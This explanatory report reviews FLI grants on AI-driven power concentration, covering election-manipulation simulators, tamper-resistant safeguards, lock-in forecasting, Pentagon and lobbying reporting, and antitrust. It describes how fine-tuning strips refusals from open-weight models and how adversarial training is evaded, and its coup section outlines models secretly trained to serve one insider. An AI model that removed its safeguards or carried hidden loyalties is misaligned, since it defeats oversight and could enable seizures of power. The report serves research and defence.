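A company that owns a social media platform and has AI that can manipulate its users could greatly influence an election. Defences against this are hard to test, because researchers can't ethically manipulate real voters to see what protects them. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, is to build simulations where researchers can test defences on software instead of people.

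Maximilian Puelma Touzel, who leads the project, already had a simulator of this kind. *SandboxSocial*, which he, Sarangi and colleagues published in the 2025 proceedings of the AI conference IJCAI, demonstrates it with a simulated election in a small town called Storhampton. A language model plays each resident, who has a memory, goals and a persona drawn from a real Reddit user's posts. The residents use a simulated phone to read their feed on a copy of the social network Mastodon, then decide whether to post, reply or follow someone. A controlling program, the "gamemaster", carries out their actions and updates the network. The local newspaper, the *Storhampton Gazette*, posts real headlines that a language model has rewritten to favour one candidate. After each round, the researchers survey the residents about their political views.

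To test a defence, researchers could run the town once without manipulation, once with it, and once with both the manipulation and the defence. The defence works if opinions in the third run look like those in the first. Mila's *Maximilian Puelma Touzel* page describes an early version of the simulator, in which the team showed that partisan manipulation of the residents can affect the election result.

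A later experiment makes this harder to rely on. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations with 64 to 4,096 agents each, varying seven settings at random. In some runs, they gave the best-connected position in the network to a news account that pushed one side of a divisive question. The account had no measurable effect on how often agents changed their minds or how far they came to agree. The researchers suggest that one account was too weak a signal, or that the network's shape kept it from spreading. Either could also be true of real propaganda, but a simulation in which propaganda has no effect can't show whether a defence against it works.

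The choice of language model affected agreement among the agents more than any other setting, though by itself it explained only 9% of the variance. Agreement fell in 83% of runs with one model, Minitaur, and in only 36% with another, Gemma. It would be hard to justify recommending a defence to an election authority if the recommendation could depend on which model simulates the voters.

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, found the same kind of fragility in a simulator they designed to let researchers change one component at a time. They tested whether an algorithmic feed makes people more active than a chronological one. At first it made no difference, because all the agents were close to the limit of 12 actions per round. When the limit was 20, agents took 16.91 actions with the best algorithm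 and 15.60 with the chronological feed. Both numbers were implausibly high, since each agent saw only ten posts per round. When the researchers told agents to think before acting, they took only about two actions, and the difference between the feeds narrowed or disappeared.

They also reproduced another team's simulation of echo chambers, in which agents come to share their neighbours' opinions. The effect persisted when they moved the simulation to a Twitter-like platform. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Qwen model, agents still changed their opinions but no longer moved closer to their neighbours' views.

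Better data might help. For *BluePrint*, Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) collected 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2025 Canadian election. They removed identifying details and grouped the users into types, so researchers can train a model to behave like each type. The models they tested wrote plausible posts but struggled to reproduce how real communities behave, such as who likes or replies to what. In the 595 simulations, training on this data made the agents write more like people, but a program built to tell their writing from human writing was still right about 96% of the time.

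In *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Puelma Touzel and his co-authors warn that people may start using unvalidated simulators for high-stakes decisions, and call on the field to agree on shared benchmarks before expanding further. Larooij and Törnberg, who are outside the team, had reached a similar conclusion in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). In October 2026, Puelma Touzel's group proposed a minimum test: an agent should behave the same when researchers reword its instructions, which language models often fail to do, and should change its behaviour in the right direction when its circumstances change.

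These papers are mostly about how to build a trustworthy simulator, and work on defences has barely begun. It is unclear how much of this research FLI funded. Puelma Touzel and colleagues credit Canadian research funders and Axiom Futures for supporting *SandboxSocial*, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* names no funder in its acknowledgements.

Even with a perfect simulator, it would matter who used the results. A platform's owner is in the best position to install a defence, which is fine if the manipulator is a foreign government or a troll farm, but FLI was also worried about manipulation by the owner. If the owner biases the feed, the simulator would mainly help regulators and journalists learn what kind of bias to look for. An accurate simulator would also help anyone rehearsing a manipulation campaign, as Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge.

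### The Center for AI Safety: safeguards that survive tampering

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, received its award to issue its own call for proposals for tamper-resistant safeguards. These are protections in an open-weight model that keep working after someone has modified the model.

If such safeguards held, a developer could publish a capable model without also publishing a tool for making weapons. Governments would have less reason to restrict open models, and more people could run AI that no company controls.

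This is difficult because developers usually make models safe by training them to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves most of their knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can largely remove the refusals by training the model a little more on examples where it complies. They can do this in private and try as often as they like.

The Mila team's work shows how routine such modification is. Commercial models tend to be agreeable and to avoid personal opinions, which makes them poor stand-ins for people arguing online. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues therefore trained small sets of extra parameters on Bluesky posts and attached them to four open models. The modified agents based on one of these, a Qwen model, changed their opinions almost four times as often as the originals. This was harmless, but someone with different training data could use the same technique to remove a model's refusals.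 A safeguard has to distinguish good modifications from bad ones, because blocking all further training would make the model useless to researchers like these.

One of the two main ways to attempt this is to simulate attacks during training. The training program repeatedly copies the model, tries to strip the copy's safeguards, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the original to make the next attempt less effective. It also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, since training could otherwise make the model safe by making it useless. The weakness is that an attacker may still succeed by training the model in a way the developers didn't simulate, such as at a different speed or on different data.

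In the second, the developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed texts on biological weapons, from the training data, so the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But an attacker who has the missing texts can train the model on them or paste them into a prompt. Filtering also works only for knowledge that is fairly separate from everything else. A developer can't, for example, filter out the ability to write persuasive propaganda and still have a model that writes well.

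Neither method can make a model immune to tampering, since an attacker with enough data and compute could always retrain it completely. A more reasonable goal is to make removing a safeguard cost about as much as building an equally dangerous model from scratch. Partial progress toward that goal is still useful, because most people who would misuse a model can't afford to build one.

The harder problem is that attackers can choose their model. If five developers publish models of similar ability and four of them install excellent safeguards, attackers will download the fifth. The best open-weight model is currently Chinese, so research funded by an American non-profit will do little unless Chinese developers adopt it too. Good safeguards would also remove an argument against publishing a model, but they wouldn't give companies that profit from closed models a reason to open them.

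### Formation Research: the odds of getting stuck

Formation Research received the smallest award, for a project led by Alfie Lamerton. The group will study how close AI is to making a concentration of power permanent, which may be the most important question and is one the power call had left open. It will forecast the probability of different kinds of lock-in, where a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time. It will also describe the most serious threats in detail, develop interventions against them, and build a benchmark that measures how much a given AI system adds to the risk.

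A simple calculation shows why the forecasting is hard. Suppose a regime has the same chance *h* of falling in any given year. The probability that it survives for *T* years is then

(1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

If *h* is 1%, the regime has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI surveillance cuts *h* to 0.1%, those chances rise to about 90% and 37%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on *h*, and distinguishing 1% from 0.1% would take hundreds of years of observations across many regimes that already use advanced AI. We can estimate *h* roughly from history for regimes without AI, but how much AI would change it is mostly a matter of judgement.

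The benchmark looks more useful because it concerns behavior people can observe now. Testers could ask a model to help a fictional president cancel an election, or to write software that secretly gives one executive control over a company's other AI systems, and record how often it complies. A developer could act on the result before releasing the model.

Such a test would still miss a good deal, because lock-in could come about without any single answer looking wrong. Through millions of harmless requests, governments and companies could hand over one task after another until they could no longer manage without the system or its owner. Researchers would also learn little from the benchmark about an owner who trains a private version to obey, the person FLI was most worried about.

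## What did the journalism, legal, political and public-participation projects do?

Most of the other nine awards went to people using reporting, legal analysis or political research to study how AI concentrates power. FLI's program page describes five of these nine projects and omits the other four. The two newsrooms have the clearest results so far.

### AI companies and the Pentagon

FLI funded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, to investigate how AI developers gain power in politics, information and the military. The Bulletin's newsletter *The AI Power Trip* (2025) announced a year-long series on the subject and credited FLI with supporting it.

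The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), by Bernice Yeung, fits the military part of that brief. Yeung asks how technology companies that avoided the Pentagon for years became some of its favourite suppliers. She followed nine AI firms, each of which had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work. The firms' spending on defence lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

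These sums are still small. The $5.8 billion is about 0.6% of the Pentagon's budget, while the five biggest traditional contractors receive about a third of its contract spending. Because Yeung picked firms that had already succeeded, we can't tell from her figures whether lobbying helped. She would need to compare those firms with AI firms that lobbied and won nothing.

The article is more revealing about how the Pentagon now buys software. It prefers "other transaction" agreements, which NASA first used in the 1950s and which work roughly like this:

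1. The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies pitch solutions with slides and demonstrations.
2. It signs an agreement for a prototype. The usual contracting rules don't apply, including the law that requires competition.
3. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can order full production without a second competition. Congress allowed this in an amendment of fewer than 150 words to the 2016 defence bill.

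The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. They don't appear in the database people normally use to look up government contracts. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many it had signed. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some of these agreements, told Yeung that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

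One of the Pentagon's own purchasing officers spotted the amendment, and its leaders had wanted faster access to commercial technology for years because they feared falling behind China. The Pentagon also puts pressure on the companies, so it would be too simple to say that they captured it. During its dispute with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about a hundred from OpenAI signed a letter urging their own employers to resist too, objecting to domestic mass surveillance and to killing without human oversight. Javorsky expected corporate and government power to blur together, and Yeung's reporting supports her.

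### Tech money in California

CalMatters is a non-profit newsroom that covers California politics, and The Markup, its sister publication, investigates technology. FLI funded them to report on who controls AI and to expand Digital Democracy, CalMatters' platform for tracking state lawmakers, to cover AI companies' donations and lobbying.

A CalMatters story carried by Route Fifty (2026) reported that the technology industry spent $39 million on political influence in California, as much as oil and gas. According to CalMatters' *Big tech spends big in California*, one company spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it started in 2010. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave $95,000 at the request of five legislators. California calls such gifts "behested payments", and they let a company please a politician without donating to a campaign.

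The total includes crypto firms, so it overstates how much AI companies spend. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant in the story, says $39 million isn't a huge amount in statewide politics.

Companies don't always lobby openly. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes how Google quietly recruited small businesses to oppose a California privacy bill. Google had done the same a year earlier with a similar bill, which the governor vetoed. The reporters say the earlier campaign worked, but concede that nobody can tell how effective the new one was. The story is about online advertising, so it may have nothing to do with FLI's grant. But it shows a limit of the tools FLI is paying for, because a database of official positions would list Google as neutral.

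Digital Democracy can also show how often a group gets the outcomes it wants on bills, which is more useful than adding up dollars. For a story on LAist, CalMatters used it to compare an oil industry group's positions on 18 bills with what happened to them, and found that the group got its way two-thirds of the time. A similar count for AI companies would be very informative, as long as readers also knew how many bills fail anyway, because a company can look influential by opposing a bill that would have failed without its opposition.

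FLI lobbies for AI regulation, and here it paid journalists to investigate companies that often lobby against such regulation. Readers ought to know that, but Yeung's article doesn't mention FLI. An editor's note does disclose that Yeung has joined a copyright settlement in which Anthropic pays authors around $3,000 per book. If FLI's grant paid for the article, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists left out a larger interest than the one it disclosed. Its editorial independence policy may well keep funders away from individual stories, but FLI had already influenced what the magazine covered by paying for a series about AI companies' power.

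### When breaking up a company is a security risk

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, is working with the Institute for Law & AI on how American agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases against AI companies. According to IST's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, IST has narrowed the project to what a court should order once a company has lost, leaving alone the standards for deciding whether the company broke the law.

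The conflict is old. In 1949, the US government sued to separate the telephone company AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which also did military work. The Defense Department objected, and the 1956 settlement left the two together. The department objected again in 1981, when the government was trying to break up all of AT&T, but the breakup went ahead.

An AI case could be harder. If a court found that a lab had an illegal monopoly and ordered it to share its best model with three competitors, that would help competition, but spies would then have four companies to steal the model from. Splitting up the lab might be no safer if the military used its systems and the split divided the people who monitored them among different companies.

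IST says it doesn't want to exempt companies from scrutiny or put security above competition. But a company that sells to the military can claim that almost any remedy would endanger the country, and Yeung's reporting suggests that more AI companies will soon be able to make that claim. IST's framework will need a way to tell which claims are true, preferably one that doesn't rely on the company or its biggest government customer.

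The project looks only at remedies, so it also leaves out a more immediate problem. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, a study of historical precedents, notes that AI firms may run into antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Just Security reports that this already happens with security cooperation. A researcher who discovers an attack on one lab's models might want to warn a competitor, but the law is too unclear for company lawyers to allow direct contact. The government could fix this by declaring certain kinds of cooperation legal, but it would have to define them carefully, because an agreement to delay dangerous models can look a lot like a cartel's agreement to restrict supply.

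### Scoring countries

Keir Reid leads the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative's project to create an index of how much AI helps to concentrate power under different kinds of government. The index will cover both mature democracies and dictatorships, and will document AI's part in making governments more authoritarian. FLI doesn't explain in its summary how the scoring will work.

A separate pilot index shows how difficult this is. Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues, in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, scored 27 countries on how well protected they are against AI-assisted moves towards authoritarian rule. They used 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the health of democracy, and grouped them under five headings: economic inequality, information, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarization. To make the indicators comparable, they rescaled each one by the formula

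(*x* − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

where *x* is the country's own value. A country's overall score is the average of its five headings. Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6, and the top ten were all liberal democracies.

That result is less informative than it looks. Three-quarters of the indicators measure democracy, and the team included them so that authoritarian states would score worse at the same level of AI capability. Under the formula, each score also depends on which countries are in the sample, so adding a country with a worse record than China's would improve every other country's score.

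The ranking also depends on the type of average. Suppose one country scores 80 under four headings and 30 under the fifth, while another scores 68 under all five. The ordinary average puts the first country ahead, by 70 to 68. A geometric average, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is pulled down more by a low score and puts the first country behind, by 66 to 68. New Zealand, which does relatively badly on polarization, drops from 10th to 19th when the team switches to the geometric average. More data won't settle which average to use, because the choice depends on whether a strong economy can make up for a divided public.

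The team penalised authoritarian states partly because of a conversation with Jeba Sania, whose unpublished case studies for FLI found that these states become dangerous with less capable AI than democracies do. It isn't clear whether this work is part of the Cambridge award. If the Cambridge index builds in the same assumption, it can't be used to test that assumption, and its scores for mature democracies may understate the risk.

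### Surveillance after an emergency

Another project, probably the work of Project Libertas, reviews laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance. It uses expert interviews and research on terrorism, security and emergency powers to work out how AI is most likely to concentrate power, where governments are vulnerable and what could prevent abuse. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to list projects alphabetically by recipient, and this one comes after OpenMined, which leaves only Project Libertas and the Peace Research and Education Program as possible recipients. FLI names Marine Ragnet as the investigator for the latter but gives no summary of its project.

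Emergency powers are worth studying because governments rarely give all of them back. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had written several of the powers into ordinary law.

AI makes this more dangerous by removing a practical limit on surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still couldn't read or listen to everything. Software that can do so would let a government keep watching everyone after an emergency at little cost, with far fewer employees who might refuse orders or tell a journalist.

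The same review could have helped the researchers who designed global institutions, since most people would want to know how to revoke an international inspectorate's powers.

### What FLI asked for and what it funded

The four awards without a summary total about $1.5 million, more than a quarter of the money. They went to the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Collective Intelligence Design, Convergence Analysis and whichever of the two groups above didn't get the surveillance review grant. The first two probably work on public participation. FLI had invited proposals for new ways to learn what the public wants, and in 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Such exercises give people some power only if the company has to follow the result. FLI doesn't state on its page what these four grants are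 meant to produce or by when.

| Topic FLI invited | Closest award |
|---|---|
| Public AI | None identifiable |
| Assistants loyal to their users | None identifiable |
| Income redistribution | None identifiable |
| Legal remedies against AI companies | Institute for Security and Technology, in part |
| Safe release of open models | Center for AI Safety |
| Incentives to share the benefits of AI | OpenMined |
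| New ways to learn public preferences | Possibly the two collective-intelligence groups |

One of the undisclosed projects could still fill a gap. FLI also supports work on income elsewhere. It separately lists the Windfall Trust, which wants to build a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. The absence of assistants is more surprising, given how keen Javorsky was on them. The legal project fits its topic only loosely. FLI asked how to make legal action against AI companies more effective, while IST is studying when a successful case could do harm.

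FLI's list consisted mostly of solutions, but five of the nine projects it describes mainly investigate or measure the problem: the two newsrooms, the Cambridge index, the surveillance review and Formation Research's work on lock-in. FLI says its initial goal was to find out who was working on power concentration and how, so the awards may reflect who applied as much as what FLI wanted. If few people were ready to build a loyal assistant for $500,000, FLI would have learned that from the call.

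### Coups and slower ways to lose control

The theory of AI-driven power concentration became much more specific after FLI's final deadline. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three things that could let a small group seize a country:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, and this removes the people who could refuse.
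- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The army or the civil service then installs it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons, and use it before others catch up.

FLI's grants touch on the first of these. The surveillance review should show which laws would restrain a president, and the Bulletin is reporting on the contracts that bring AI into the military. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning of how such risks could arise. But a coup breaks the law by definition, so legal limits help only if someone, or some AI system, refuses an illegal order. None of the projects FLI describes focuses mainly on building AI systems that would refuse such orders.

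The grants do even less about secret loyalties. Journalists can't find a secret loyalty by reading lobbying records, and a country with excellent democratic institutions can still install a compromised model. Finding one would take technical auditors who can examine how a company trained its models. Tamper-resistant safeguards might reduce exclusive access, but only if companies chose to publish their best models.

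*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) provides a baseline that FLI's call lacked. No country currently earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Exceeding either level wouldn't prove that a takeover was under way, but income shares are easier to track than "power", and an index could include them.

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In early 2025, a team led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas argued that even gradual progress in AI could steadily erode human control over society's main systems, according to an article reproduced in DebateUS's *A.I. Daily #2*. Javorsky's point about workers losing their leverage also applies to citizens under this "gradual disempowerment". Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and their work, and they would have less reason to listen if AI did most of the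 work and generated most of the tax revenue.

Of the projects FLI describes, Formation Research's comes closest to this risk, because a power structure can become permanent without a coup. The most relevant topic on FLI's list, how people keep their agency once their labour has lost its value, has no identifiable award. The Windfall Trust would help with the lost income but do less about the lost leverage, since people living on its payments would have no work to withhold if someone decided to cut those payments.
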